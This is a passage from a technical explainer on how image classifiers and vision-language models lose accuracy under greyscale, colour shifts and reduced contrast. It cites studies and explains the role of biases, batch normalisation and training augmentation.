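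In greyscale, AlexNet lost about three times as many points of accuracy with 1,000 labels as with 16, and GoogLeNet lost nearly four times as many. When categories are broad, mistaking one object for a similar one often doesn't count as an error, and colour often distinguishes such objects. Burgert and colleagues' ResNet50, which kept 92% of its accuracy in greyscale, also had only 16 categories to choose from. Some of the difference between the 1,000-label and 16-label results may come from the images, because Geirhos and colleagues took theirs from the training set.

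The score matters in a similar way. VGG-M lost 23.6 points of top-1 accuracy but 16.2 points of top-5 accuracy.

**Choice of images.** EfficientNet-B0 still classified about 80% of the pictures correctly in Swingler's test but kept 87% of its original accuracy in De and Pedersen's, although both tests desaturated the pictures in HSV. One likely reason is that Swingler used pictures that ResNet50 had already classified correctly, which makes losses look larger.

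Rafegas and colleagues called their test preliminary and did not say how large the subset was. Their result is similar to AlexNet's in the larger tests, so it is plausible for a network of that age, but its margin of error is unknown.

In De and Pedersen's test, AlexNet lost five times as many points of accuracy as NFNet-F5 on the same images and labels. A greyscale result from AlexNet or VGG-M is therefore weak evidence of how a classifier from 2021 or later will handle greyscale images.

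### People without colour

Removing colour reduced people's accuracy less than the networks' in the same experiment by Geirhos and colleagues. Three people each classified 640 colour and 640 greyscale pictures into the 16 categories. The table gives the losses with 95% intervals.

| | Points lost in greyscale | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.5 | −2.9 to 3.9 |
| Person 2 | 1.3 | −2.3 to 4.8 |
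| Person 3 | 3.9 | 0.1 to 7.7 |
| GoogLeNet | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.8 |
| VGG-16 | 3.8 | 3.0 to 4.6 |
| AlexNet | 7.7 | 6.6 to 8.9 |

The three people lost 1.9 points on average, and no individual's loss was statistically significant after the team corrected for multiple comparisons. AlexNet clearly depended on colour more than people did. The evidence is weaker for GoogLeNet and VGG-16, whose losses fell within the range of the three people's losses.

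Accuracy alone may understate how much people use colour. *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition* (Singh, Bay and Mirabile, 2020) describes experiments in which the psychologists Tanaka and Presnell measured how quickly people named objects. People were fastest with normal colours, slower with greyscale and slowest with wrong colours. Colour helped with natural objects such as fruit but made little difference for man-made ones such as aeroplanes.

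### Which classes need colour

CNNs show a similar divide between natural and man-made objects. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues, 2017) converted the ImageNet validation images to greyscale and compared GoogLeNet's results for different groups of classes.

| Group or class | Change in greyscale |
|---|---|
| Dishes | −67% |
| Fruits | −60% |
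| Vegetables | −43% |
| Wheeled vehicles | −3% |
| Structures | −3% |
| Measuring instruments | −1% |
| Electronic equipment | 0% |
| Seats | 0% |
| Lifeboats | −84% |
| Tennis balls | −58% |
| Jack-o'-lanterns | −48% |
| Lipsticks | −42% |

GoogLeNet's overall greyscale loss in De and Pedersen's test was 16%, but the loss was far larger for fruit than for furniture. Someone who needs a classifier for a supermarket checkout should expect a loss well above that average, while someone who needs one for office equipment may see none.

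Alsallakh and colleagues looked for an explanation in the training pictures. Vehicles and seats appear in many colours, so the network has to learn features that work without colour. Lifeboats, tennis balls and lipsticks are also man-made, but they appeared in typical colours, and GoogLeNet relied on those colours even where the object had a distinctive shape. How much the network relies on colour to recognise a class therefore seems to depend on how varied the colours of that class are in the training set, and not simply on whether the object is natural.

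The group scores leave out confusions within a group, such as an orange labelled as a lemon, so accuracy for single kinds of fruit may have dropped further. It is also unclear what the percentages measure. The paper defines them as precision, the share of pictures labelled as fruit that show fruit. But the errors it describes are food pictures that GoogLeNet labelled as tableware, containers or fish, and these would mainly lower recall, the share of fruit pictures that are labelled as fruit.

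Colour matters even more when all the classes are similar species. Singh and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small CNN, on colour pictures from six data sets, then tested it on greyscale copies and on copies with switched colour channels, in which a red strawberry turns blue. They trained one version from scratch and started another from weights pretrained on ImageNet. Each table cell lists accuracy in colour, in greyscale and with switched channels.

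| Data set | Classes | Trained from scratch | Pre-trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (animals and vehicles) | 10 | 70 / 64 / 52% | 88 / 81 / 73% |
| Pets (cat and dog breeds) | 37 | 69 / 48 / 32% | 89 / 72 / 62% |
| CIFAR-100 (tiny pictures) | 100 | 59 / 30 / 23% | 61 / 34 / 32% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 41 / 19 / 15% | 48 / 24 / 22% |
| Flowers | 102 | 92 / 17 / 10% | 97 / 65 / 56% |
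| Birds | 200 | 61 / 12 / 6% | 77 / 31 / 18% |

Among the classifiers trained from scratch, the flower classifier had by far the best clean accuracy, but it got five out of six greyscale pictures wrong. Pre-training raised its clean accuracy by only 5 points but its greyscale accuracy by 48. A tester who looked only at the clean scores would have thought the two versions nearly equal.

Singh and colleagues suggest that the number of classes might matter, because the two data sets with the smallest losses have the fewest classes. This can't be the whole explanation, because CIFAR-100 and the flower set have almost the same number of classes, yet the network trained from scratch kept half of its accuracy on CIFAR-100 and less than a fifth on flowers.

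The two teams disagree about where colour dependence comes from. Singh and colleagues attribute it more to the data than to the design of the network, because the data sets ranked similarly across four different CNNs. One of the four, BagNet-9, processes only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, so it can't use an object's overall shape. Mertens and colleagues concluded that training data has little or no effect after comparing networks trained on ImageNet, on a version of ImageNet repainted in other styles, and on Places365, a collection of scenes.

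The disagreement may come from the choice of data. ImageNet and Places365 contain varied subjects that differ in shape and layout, whereas two species of bird may have the same shape but different plumage. Even the results of Mertens and colleagues show some effect of the data. Under saturation changes, DenseNet161 kept its label for 94.6% of images when trained on ImageNet but only 86.3% when trained on Places365. AlexNet's figures were almost equal, at 74.6% and 75.6%.

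### Wrong colour compared with missing colour

In Singh and colleagues' table, networks did worse on images with switched colour channels than on greyscale images, for every data set and both kinds of training. Greyscale only removes the colour information, while switching the channels can make a bird look like a different species.

De and Pedersen got less clear results when they set the hue of every pixel to zero, which turns all colours into shades of red but keeps their saturation. The ResNet scored 67.6% on these pictures, almost the same as in greyscale (67.4%). GoogLeNet did better on the red pictures (65.7%) than on the grey ones (58.9%). Some of the new errors matched the tint, as networks tended to predict labels such as "meat market", "pomegranate" and "red wine".

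Colour casts were much more harmful. De and Pedersen made them by setting one or two of the red, green and blue channels to zero:

| Channels kept | ResNet | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Red and green (yellow cast) | 67.0% | 23.3% |
| Green and blue (cyan cast) | 60.6% | 12.8% |
| Red and blue (magenta cast) | 48.6% | 4.2% |
| Green only | 44.4% | 4.6% |
| Red only | 43.3% | 4.4% |
| Blue only | 18.6% | 0.9% |

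Networks often labelled the blue pictures as jellyfish, other underwater objects or night scenes. By 2021 the best networks did far better. An EfficientNet-B7 trained with extra unlabelled pictures scored 63.2% on the blue pictures.

All of these edits change brightness as well as colour. Keeping only the blue channel turns white into pure blue, which has a brightness of 29 out of 255 by the usual greyscale formula, so the whole picture becomes dark. Switching channels can turn pure green into pure red, which lowers its brightness from 150 to 76. A hue shift that turns yellow into blue darkens it even more. Part of the loss attributed to wrong colour may therefore come from a changed pattern of light and dark. A cleaner test would change the hue and hold the lightness constant, for example in CIELAB.

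Greyscale may also do less harm because it changes the images less. Singh and colleagues compared the spread of pixel values before and after each edit, on a scale where 0 means no difference. For STL-10, the difference was 0.06 for greyscale, 0.10 for switched channels and 0.30 for a photographic negative.

### Transformers and vision-language models

Recent tests suggest that large models tolerate greyscale well on general questions but much less well on tasks where they have learned to rely on colour. In 2026, Saxena and colleagues measured how simple colour changes affected nine open-weight vision-language models on the general questions of MMBench and the harder, exam-style questions of MMMU-Pro.

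| Change | Points lost, MMBench | Points lost, MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Colour channels swapped | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| Photographic negative | 10.1 | 1.4 |

The models answered about 88% of the MMBench questions correctly with the original pictures and lost less than 4% of that accuracy when the pictures were greyscale. The loss was about 7% of the 46.7 points they gained from having a picture at all. On MMMU-Pro, a loss of 0.4 points is about 2 of 532 questions, too few to distinguish from no loss.

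Swapping the colour channels hurt these models' performance no more than converting the images to greyscale, whereas it did more harm to Singh and colleagues' small CNNs. This may be because few of the questions require telling similar species apart. Using negatives hurt performance more than either change, probably because a negative reverses light and dark as well as colour.

A loss of 3.2 points on MMBench is about 28 of the 869 questions. We can't tell from the average whether the models recognised objects slightly less well throughout or failed only the few questions about colour. *ColorBench* (2025) offers a way to distinguish the two. It has nine versions of each of 493 pictures that differ only in hue. Some versions recolour a large area irrelevant to the question, so if a model's answer changes on these, the new colour has misled it.

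A model may also answer a question about colour correctly when the picture has none. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, studied five transformers that turn pictures into embeddings, including CLIP and DINOv2. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict an object's usual colour from the picture's embedding. They used 708 kinds of object and ten colours, and tested each probe on kinds of object that were not in its training data.

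For the smallest DINOv2 model, the probe identified the colour of 71.1% of objects in colour pictures and 46.2% in greyscale ones. For the largest, which has 50 times as many weights, the figures were 80.6% and 51.8%. Always choosing the most common colour would have been right only 14% of the time, so the probes recovered a good deal of information about colour from the greyscale pictures.

This could come from traces of the real colour that remain in greyscale, such as the lightness of yellow. To check, Chen and colleagues took pictures of objects in false colours, such as a blue strawberry, converted them to greyscale and evened out their brightness. The probes could no longer detect the false colour but still predicted the usual one better than chance. The encoders seem to link a strawberry's shape and texture with red, much as a person does looking at a black-and-white photograph. A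 correct answer to "What colour is the strawberry?" is therefore weak evidence that a model detects colour, unless the test includes strawberries in unusual colours.

Object recognition also got worse in greyscale, although a second set of probes could still identify many of the objects. The team also evened out the brightness in its main greyscale test, which changes contrast, so these results don't measure the effect of colour alone.

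Robots can depend on colour far more strongly. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) tested vision-language-action models, which turn camera pictures and written instructions into movements. On three sets of simulated tasks, the standard model's success rate fell to near zero in greyscale. A version trained with simple augmentation was almost unaffected. On one set, its success rates with and without colour were within a percentage point of each other, at about 90%. The paper treats this insensitivity to colour as a defect. The tasks rarely involved objects of the same shape in different colours, so the model had learned to ignore colour, and a robot that ignores colour can't follow an instruction to pick up the red cup and leave the blue one.

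## Tracing a contrast or colour change through the network

Lowering a picture's contrast mostly multiplies the signals inside a CNN by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of the labels unchanged. But the network also adds constants at many layers. These do not shrink with the signals, so at low contrast they can determine the label. Removing colour instead stops some filters from responding and hardly changes the responses of others.

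### How a filter responds to a faded picture

A filter's response is a weighted sum of the pixel values it covers. After a blend with a constant *m* at contrast level *c*, it becomes

new response = *c* × old response + (1 − *c*) × *m* × *S*

where *S* is the sum of the filter's weights. If the weights add up to zero, the second term vanishes and the response simply shrinks to the fraction *c*.

Many edge detectors have weights that add up to zero or close to it, because they subtract one side of a small patch from the other. For example, a filter with the weights −1, 0 and +1 gives a response of 150 on three neighbouring pixels of 50, 100 and 200. Blending with mid-grey at *c* = 0.5 changes the pixels to about 89, 114 and 164, and the response halves to 75. A filter that averages the three pixels has weights that add up to 1, so the constant added by the blending stays in its response. That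 response rises from 117 to 122, even though the contrast has halved.

The shrinking by *c* is only approximate in real networks, because the weights of trained filters rarely add up to exactly zero. CNNs also usually pad the picture with a border of zeros. Where a filter overlaps that border, it covers only part of the blended picture, so the constant does not cancel.

### Why the top label can survive

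After each filter, most CNNs apply a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on positive responses and replaces negative ones with zero. Halving a filter's response therefore halves the ReLU's output, or leaves it at zero if the response was negative. Max pooling keeps the strongest response in each window, so halving every response halves its output too. The shortcuts in a ResNet add a layer's input to its output, and if both halve, so does their sum.

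Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022) combined these steps into a proof in *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias*. If a network has no added constants (biases), multiplying its input by any positive number *s* multiplies all its class scores by *s*. The highest score stays the highest, so the label cannot change.

Suppose such a network chooses between "lemon" and "tennis ball", with scores of 3 and 1. The softmax turns these into a confidence of 0.88 in "lemon". Halving the input gives scores of 1.5 and 0.5. "Lemon" still has the higher score, but the confidence drops to 0.73. Reducing the input to a tenth of its original value gives scores of 0.3 and 0.1, and a confidence of 0.55. Confidence also fell with contrast for the test pictures that Dodge and Karam printed.

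### How biases change the label

Most networks do have biases. Suppose the lemon's score comes entirely from the picture and equals 4*c*, while the tennis ball's score is *c* + 1, with the 1 coming from a bias:

| Contrast level | Lemon | Tennis ball | Top label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | Lemon | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | Lemon | 0.62 |
| 1/3 | 1.33 | 1.33 | Tie | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | Tennis ball | 0.60 |
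| 0 | 0 | 1 | Tennis ball | 0.73 |

Below a contrast level of one third, the label is wrong. As the contrast falls further, the confidence rises again even though the picture contains less information, so a program that rejects uncertain predictions would not catch the error.

Biases in earlier layers can remove features altogether. A neuron with a filter response of 5 at full contrast and a bias of −2 outputs 3. At a contrast level of 0.5 it outputs 0.5, and at 0.4 or below it outputs 0.

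Only the constants affect the network's output on a blank picture, so it gives the same label every time. Geng and colleagues fed an all-zero image to ResNets, EfficientNet and a Vision Transformer and found that these networks strongly favoured particular labels, whereas their bias-free networks rated all labels as equally likely. This may explain why the networks in the 2017 comparison with people gave the same few answers more often as contrast fell.

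Geng and colleagues also trained pairs of networks that differed only in whether they had biases. They then multiplied the test images by smaller and smaller numbers. These are the results for ResNet50 on ImageNet:

| Multiplier | With biases | Without biases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.4% | 73.8% |
| 0.25 | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| 0.15 | 57.8% | 73.8% |
| 0.1 | 47.3% | 73.8% |
| 0.05 | 21.8% | 73.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.2% | 73.8% |

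Leaving out the biases lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 points but removed the whole decline. The harm from biases varies widely. At a multiplier of 0.25, a ResNet18 with biases fell from 67.6% to 19.9% on CIFAR-100, while a simple network for handwritten digits lost only one point.

The bias-free networks kept the same accuracy even when the input was multiplied by 0.0001, but users should not expect this from image files. The result is possible only with unrounded decimals, because every pixel in an 8-bit file would round to 0. The paper describes the change as lower contrast, but multiplying the pixel values blends the image with black. The proof does not cover a blend with mid-grey, which also adds a constant to the input.

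A stricter design can handle added constants too. *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising* (2026) describes denoising networks whose filters have no biases and leave a uniform image unchanged. These networks also replace the ReLU with an operation that sorts pairs of channels. A ReLU would not work here because it cuts off at zero, so adding a constant to its input does not always add the same constant to its output. If a classifier's scores all shrank by the same factor and rose by the same constant, the highest-scoring class would stay the same.

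### Batch normalisation acts like a bias

ResNets and many other CNNs rescale their signals with batch normalisation layers. For each filter, the layer subtracts a mean μ from the response and divides by a standard deviation σ, then multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. In normal use, μ and σ are fixed numbers stored during training.

Suppose a filter has a stored mean of 10, a stored standard deviation of 4, a learned scale of 1 and a shift of 0. A response of 18 becomes (18 − 10)/4 = 2. At half the contrast, the response is 9, which becomes (9 − 10)/4 = −0.25. The following ReLU sets this negative value to zero, so the feature disappears even though the filter still responded to it. Subtracting the stored mean has the same effect as adding a bias of −10 that stays fixed when the contrast falls.

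With statistics measured on the low-contrast pictures, the mean would be 5 and the standard deviation 2, so the response would be (9 − 5)/2 = 2, as before. New statistics also remove the constant left by a filter whose weights do not add up to zero, if all the pictures have the same contrast level and blend target. ImageNet-C blends each picture with its own average colour, so the constant varies between pictures and the correction is incomplete.

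*Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (Nado, Padhy and colleagues, 2020) examined these signals in a ResNet-20. Altered pictures pushed the signals outside their training range, so later layers received inputs unlike any they had been trained on. Normalizing with statistics from the altered pictures brought the signals back into range.

### Re-estimating the statistics from test images

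Re-estimating the stored statistics needs no labels and does not change the learned weights. In the main study of the method, *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020), Schneider, Rusak and colleagues replaced the stored statistics of a ResNet-50 with those of the ImageNet-C pictures, separately for each corruption and strength. Average accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%, and error fell on every corruption, including contrast.

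The number of pictures matters, because a few pictures give a poor estimate of the mean and spread. With new statistics alone, the ResNet-50 needed about eight pictures to do better than with the stored ones, and gains were small beyond 32 to 64. For smaller numbers, Schneider and colleagues mixed the two sets:

mean = (*N* × stored mean + *n* × new mean) / (*N* + *n*)

Here *n* is the number of test pictures, and *N* sets how much weight the stored value gets. They mixed the variances in the same way. With *N* = 16, even one picture lowered the mean corruption error from 76.7 to 71.4. The full set of pictures lowered it to 62.2.

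Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) published exact results for contrast in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*. They tested a small ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10-C at the third strength, which is a contrast level of 0.4 in YAMLE's copy of the code, and recalculated the network's batch normalisation statistics from 32 pictures. For comparison, they trained a network on each corruption.

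| Change | Stored statistics | New statistics | Trained on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 33.4% | 62.3% | 87.6% |
| Motion blur | 65.9% | 75.6% | 90.4% |
| Contrast | 80.6% | 80.6% | 91.6% |
| Brightness | 90.4% | 82.6% | 91.6% |
| JPEG compression | 76.1% | 68.8% | 86.4% |

New statistics raised the network's score on low-contrast pictures by only 0.06 points, which is surprising because they should largely cancel a change in contrast. They lowered its score on brightened pictures by almost 8 points, although brightening had barely harmed this network, so estimating the statistics from 32 pictures seems to do some damage itself. With new statistics, the network scored almost as well on low-contrast pictures as on brightened ones. The method may therefore have repaired most of the contrast damage while causing about as much new damage.

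*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) supports this reading with larger batches of 200 pictures and a larger network, a WideResNet-28-10. Over all 75 combinations of corruption and strength in CIFAR-10-C, new statistics raised accuracy by an average of 12.2 points. They lowered it in seven cases, including contrast at the mildest strength, where the network was already at least 90% accurate. At the four stronger contrast levels, they did not lower accuracy.

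Another way to avoid losing accuracy on unaltered pictures is to identify the corruption first and then load batch norm statistics that match it. *Dynamic Batch Norm Statistics Update for Natural Robustness* (2023) reports that this raised average accuracy by about 8% on CIFAR-10-C and 4% on ImageNet-C. Accuracy improved for every corruption except brightness and JPEG compression, and fell by less than 1% on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures.

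**Where the shift occurs.** Benz and colleagues also replaced the statistics in only one third of a network at a time. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10-C, replacing those in the first third raised average accuracy from 74.0% to 83.7%, slightly more than replacing all of them did. Replacing those in the last third added only half a point. These averages cover all the corruptions, not just contrast, but the pattern makes sense for contrast because a correction in the first layers stops the error from reaching later ones.

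Updating both the means and the variances raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 48.7%, but updating only the means lowered it to 37.2%, and updating only the variances lowered it to 34.2%. In the example above, correcting only the mean gives (9 − 5)/4 = 1 instead of 2, and correcting only the standard deviation gives (9 − 10)/2 = −0.5.

Re-estimating the statistics does not help when a batch mixes many contrast levels, because there is no common factor to remove. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and strengths together, the ResNet-50's error was 61.1% with stored statistics and 60.9% with new ones. The method also barely helped a large CNN first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, and it made an even larger version slightly worse. Such broad training seems to reduce the shift that re-estimation is meant to correct.

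Networks without batch normalisation also have this problem. Schneider and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 without any normalisation layers, and its mean corruption error was 72.0. That is only a little better than the usual network's 76.7, and much worse than the 62.2 the usual network reached with new normalisation statistics. A network without batch normalisation still has fixed constants in its biases, which a tester cannot update as easily as normalisation statistics.

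Instance normalisation uses each picture's own mean and spread for every filter, so it needs no batch. This removes a uniform loss of contrast from a single picture. But Benz and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained this way averaged 34.4% on ImageNet-C, compared with 40.2% for one with ordinary batch normalisation. Instance normalisation discards the strength of a filter's response over the whole picture, which may help to identify objects.

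Anyone publishing a contrast result for a network with batch normalisation should therefore state which statistics the network used. In PyTorch, these layers use the statistics of the current batch if they are left in training mode. A tester who does this by accident measures an adapted network, and the result for each picture depends on the others in its batch.

### The offset from mid-grey

Even before the first filter, the usual ImageNet normalisation adds a constant to a blended picture. Its means for red, green and blue are 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406, and its standard deviations are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. The average ImageNet colour is thus a slightly warm grey, darker and less blue than the mid-grey of 0.5. After a blend with mid-grey, each value becomes

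*c* × old normalised value + (1 − *c*) × (0.5 − mean) / standard deviation

The first term shrinks as contrast falls, while the second grows:

| Contrast level | Signal that remains | Red offset | Green offset | Blue offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.40 |

The offsets are in standard deviations of the training pictures. At *c* = 0.05, a blue value one standard deviation above the average ends up at 0.45, and one equally far below ends up at 0.35. The gap between them shrinks from 2 to 0.1, and both are well above the average. The network therefore receives, in effect, a faint pattern on a bluish background.

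A blend with the average ImageNet colour would produce no offset, so it tests the loss of contrast on its own. Some models scale pixel values from −1 to 1, which makes mid-grey 0, so it adds no offset either. Black produces the largest offset of the usual targets. Under the ImageNet normalisation, a blend with black at *c* = 0.05 shifts the three channels down by 1.7 to 2.0 standard deviations.

The offset probably does much less harm than the shrinking signal, since fading to black in Swingler's test hurt ResNet50 about as much as blending with mid-grey. The ImageNet-C results in *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation* (2021) also suggest this. At the highest strength, an unadapted ResNet50 scored 58.9% under brightening, which mainly shifts the values upwards, but 5.4% under reduced contrast. Filters whose weights sum to roughly zero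 would explain both results, because they remove most of an offset.

### Why blur and noise are different

Blur weakens fine features more than coarse ones, while a uniform contrast change scales both by the same factor. For example, a filter that subtracts each pixel from the next responds with 40 and −40 to a fine pattern of pixels with the values 100, 140, 100 and 140. At a contrast level of 0.5, the responses are 20 and −20. If a blur instead averages each pixel with its neighbour, all the values become 120 and the responses drop to zero, so no later rescaling can restore the pattern. The same blur has little effect on a broad edge, such as the outline of a wall.

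Noise adds responses that the scene did not cause. On an even patch of sky, the subtracting filter gives 0 at every contrast level. Random noise with a standard deviation of 10 makes the filter's response vary with a standard deviation of about 14. The ReLU passes on the positive responses, so the next layer receives texture from a patch that has none.

Dodge and Karam traced the effects of blur and noise through VGG16 using a picture of a Persian cat. Blur changed the responses in the first convolutional layer only slightly, but changed those in the last one considerably. They suggested that the network might rely on textures, which blur removes. Noise caused many extra responses in the first layer and made the last layer's responses very different from the original ones. They used only one picture and did not trace low contrast in the same way.

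New statistics can correct only part of the damage from noise. They help because noise also changes the mean and spread of the signals. In Benz and colleagues' results, new statistics raised accuracy under Gaussian noise by 29 points, but the network was still 25 points behind one trained on noisy pictures. The corresponding gap was 11 points for contrast and 9 for brightness.

Low contrast and noise together are worse than either alone, because a layer that doubles a weak signal to restore its strength also doubles the noise. Rounding errors grow relative to the signal as contrast falls, so the scaling argument is least reliable at the very low contrasts where networks fail.

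### What greyscale keeps and removes

A filter in the first layer has separate weights for red, green and blue. In a greyscale picture, all three channels hold the same value *Y*, so at each pixel the filter multiplies *Y* by the sum of its three weights. A filter with similar weights in each channel detects differences between light and dark, and responds much as before. If a filter has a positive weight for red and an equal negative weight for green, the sum is zero and the response disappears, except for a small constant from the input normalisation that is nearly the same for every shade of grey.

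A strawberry with RGB values (200, 40, 50) lies on a leaf with values (60, 110, 40). A filter that subtracts green from red gives 160 on the fruit and −50 on the leaf. In greyscale, all three channels become 89 on the fruit and 87 on the leaf, so the filter gives zero on both. The outline between them also almost vanishes, because only colour marked it. On a white plate, the fruit's outline would remain clear, and so would its pale seeds. Greyscale keeps most edges, shapes and textures, but it loses the boundaries between areas of equal lightness.

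Weakening the colour with a gain of 0.5 halves the red-green response to 80 and leaves the light-dark responses unchanged. Halving the contrast would have halved both. Weakening the colour therefore changes the balance between colour and shape, so the argument about a common factor does not apply. The label stays the same if the light-dark responses are enough to support it.

Swapping the strawberry's red and green values changes the filter's response from 160 to −160, and the negative value counts as evidence for a green object. This may be why Singh and colleagues' networks did worse on images with switched colour channels than on greyscale images.

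**Colour-selective units.** Rafegas and colleagues measured how many neurons in VGG-M prefer a colour. For each neuron, they averaged up to 100 image patches that produced the strongest responses, giving more weight to stronger responses. The average keeps a colour that the patches share, but looks greyish if their colours differ. They then measured the angle between the main direction of colour variation in this average and the axis from black to white. A neuron scores 0 if its average varies only in lightness, and higher values mean a stronger preference for a colour.

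About 40% of the neurons in the first layer were colour-selective, compared with 30% in the second and around 20% in each of the three deeper layers. The deeper layers are larger, so 20% is still about 100 neurons in each. Selectivity for particular classes increased with depth and was strongest in the last convolutional layer. Some neurons were selective for both colour and class, such as one in the fourth layer that responded most strongly to red mushrooms. The colours that neurons responded to most strongly matched colours common in ImageNet.

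These shares help explain why the same network nearly doubled its error in greyscale. If colour mattered only in the first layer, later layers might have learned to do without it. But the measure may count too many deep neurons as colour-selective. Ladybirds are nearly always red, so a neuron that detects only their spots would respond strongly to red patches and seem to prefer red. Recording the neurons' responses to greyscale copies of the same patches would show which ones depend on colour.

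### Do convolutions before pooling help?

The scaling argument does not explain why some CNNs tolerate much lower contrast than others. In *How is Contrast Encoded in Deep Neural Networks?*, Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner (2018) proposed that the difference comes from the design of the first layers. They tested eight networks on the ImageNet validation images at eleven contrast levels, blending each image with mid-grey to lower its contrast. The four networks that largely kept their accuracy down to a level of 0.4 all had more than one convolutional layer before the first max-pooling stage. The other four had only one and lost accuracy sooner as contrast fell.

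To see what happened inside the network, they found the filter with the strongest response at every position in the first five convolutional layers. They then calculated how often this filter stayed the same between two contrast levels, mainly for pictures whose label had not changed. A value of 1 means the strongest filter never changed.

| Network | Convolutions before pooling | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
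|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| VGG-19 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| VGG-16 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| VGG-16-3C | 4 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| ResNet-101 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| GoogLeNet | 1 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| AlexNet | 1 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

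In the four tolerant networks, the value was lowest in the last layer before pooling and highest in the fifth layer. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner concluded that the layer before pooling absorbs the change in contrast and keeps it from reaching later layers.

The table can be read in other ways. If all responses shrank by the same factor, the strongest filter would never change, so a low value shows that biases or offsets have a large effect in that layer, not that the layer corrects the contrast. ResNet-101 also has a higher value in its fifth layer than any of the VGG networks, although it lost accuracy sooner. Three of the four tolerant networks belong to the VGG family, so they share more than the position of the pooling stage.

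Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner retested the idea in 2019. They trained versions of InceptionV3, ResNet50 and DenseNet201 from scratch under identical conditions, with different numbers of convolutions before the first pooling stage. Versions with several convolutions did only slightly better at low contrast. The choice of optimiser (the rule that adjusts the weights during training) mattered more, and exposure to varied contrast in training mattered most. On ImageNet-C, VGG-19 did worse on contrast than ResNet-50, the opposite of what the pooling idea predicts.

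They also looked for the mechanism by comparing networks before and after brief extra training on varied contrast. The weights were more than 99.9% correlated, yet the retrained networks could classify pictures at far lower contrast. The largest differences were in the first layers. In ResNet50, certain filters that combine channels at a single pixel also stood out, but their activity looked the same whether or not the network had labelled a picture correctly. The team did not explain the mechanism.

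The scaling argument suggests that the improvement could come from small, uniform shifts in the weights. A filter that covers 3 by 3 positions in 64 channels has 576 weights. Lowering each of them by 0.001 leaves the correlation between the old and new weights at exactly 1, but it lowers their sum by 0.576, and this sum determines how the filter responds to a uniform background. Small changes to biases could have a similar effect. One could test this by copying only the retrained network's biases and filter sums into the original network and measuring how much of the improvement carries over.

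## Training a classifier to tolerate low contrast and weak colour

A few extra rounds of training on pictures of random contrast can enable an ordinary CNN to recognise objects in images that look almost blank. Similar retraining makes its predictions more stable when colours fade. In the published tests, neither kind of retraining noticeably reduced average accuracy on unaltered images. A good score on faded pictures may therefore come from the network's training, so a tester should first find out which altered pictures that training included.

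### What the training pictures already contained

AlexNet's developers varied the colours of their training pictures as early as 2012. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), a blog summary of the AlexNet paper, describes the method. The developers used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the red, green and blue values varied most across the training set, then shifted each picture's colours by random amounts along these directions. The aim was to teach the network that an object stays the same when the strength or colour of the light changes.

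Adding the same shift to every pixel's colour values in a picture leaves the differences between pixels unchanged. Training on pictures altered this way can teach a network to tolerate tints and changes in brightness, but it doesn't expose the network to low contrast.

ImageNet contains some greyscale photographs, so networks trained on it learn from them even without augmentation. De and Pedersen removed 899 greyscale pictures from the 50,000 validation images (1.8%). If the share is the same in the training set, it has about 23,000 of them. The removed pictures were unevenly spread across classes, as some classes lost none of their 50 validation images and at least one lost 15.

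More recent training recipes differ widely in how much they change colours. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) compares ordinary training with contrastive learning, in which a network learns to give similar embeddings to pictures of the same class. ("Contrastive" refers to comparing pictures, not to image contrast.) The ordinary training only cropped and flipped the pictures, while the contrastive training also changed their colours strongly. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) describes a recipe with much smaller colour changes.

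| Recipe | Contrast and saturation factors | Pictures turned grey |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, ImageNet subset | No change | None |
| Contrastive learning, ImageNet subset | 0.2 to 1.8, for 80% of pictures | 20% |
| Contrastive learning, CIFAR-10 | 0.6 to 1.4, for 80% of pictures | 20% |
| Omnivorous DINO | 0.8 to 1.2 | None listed |

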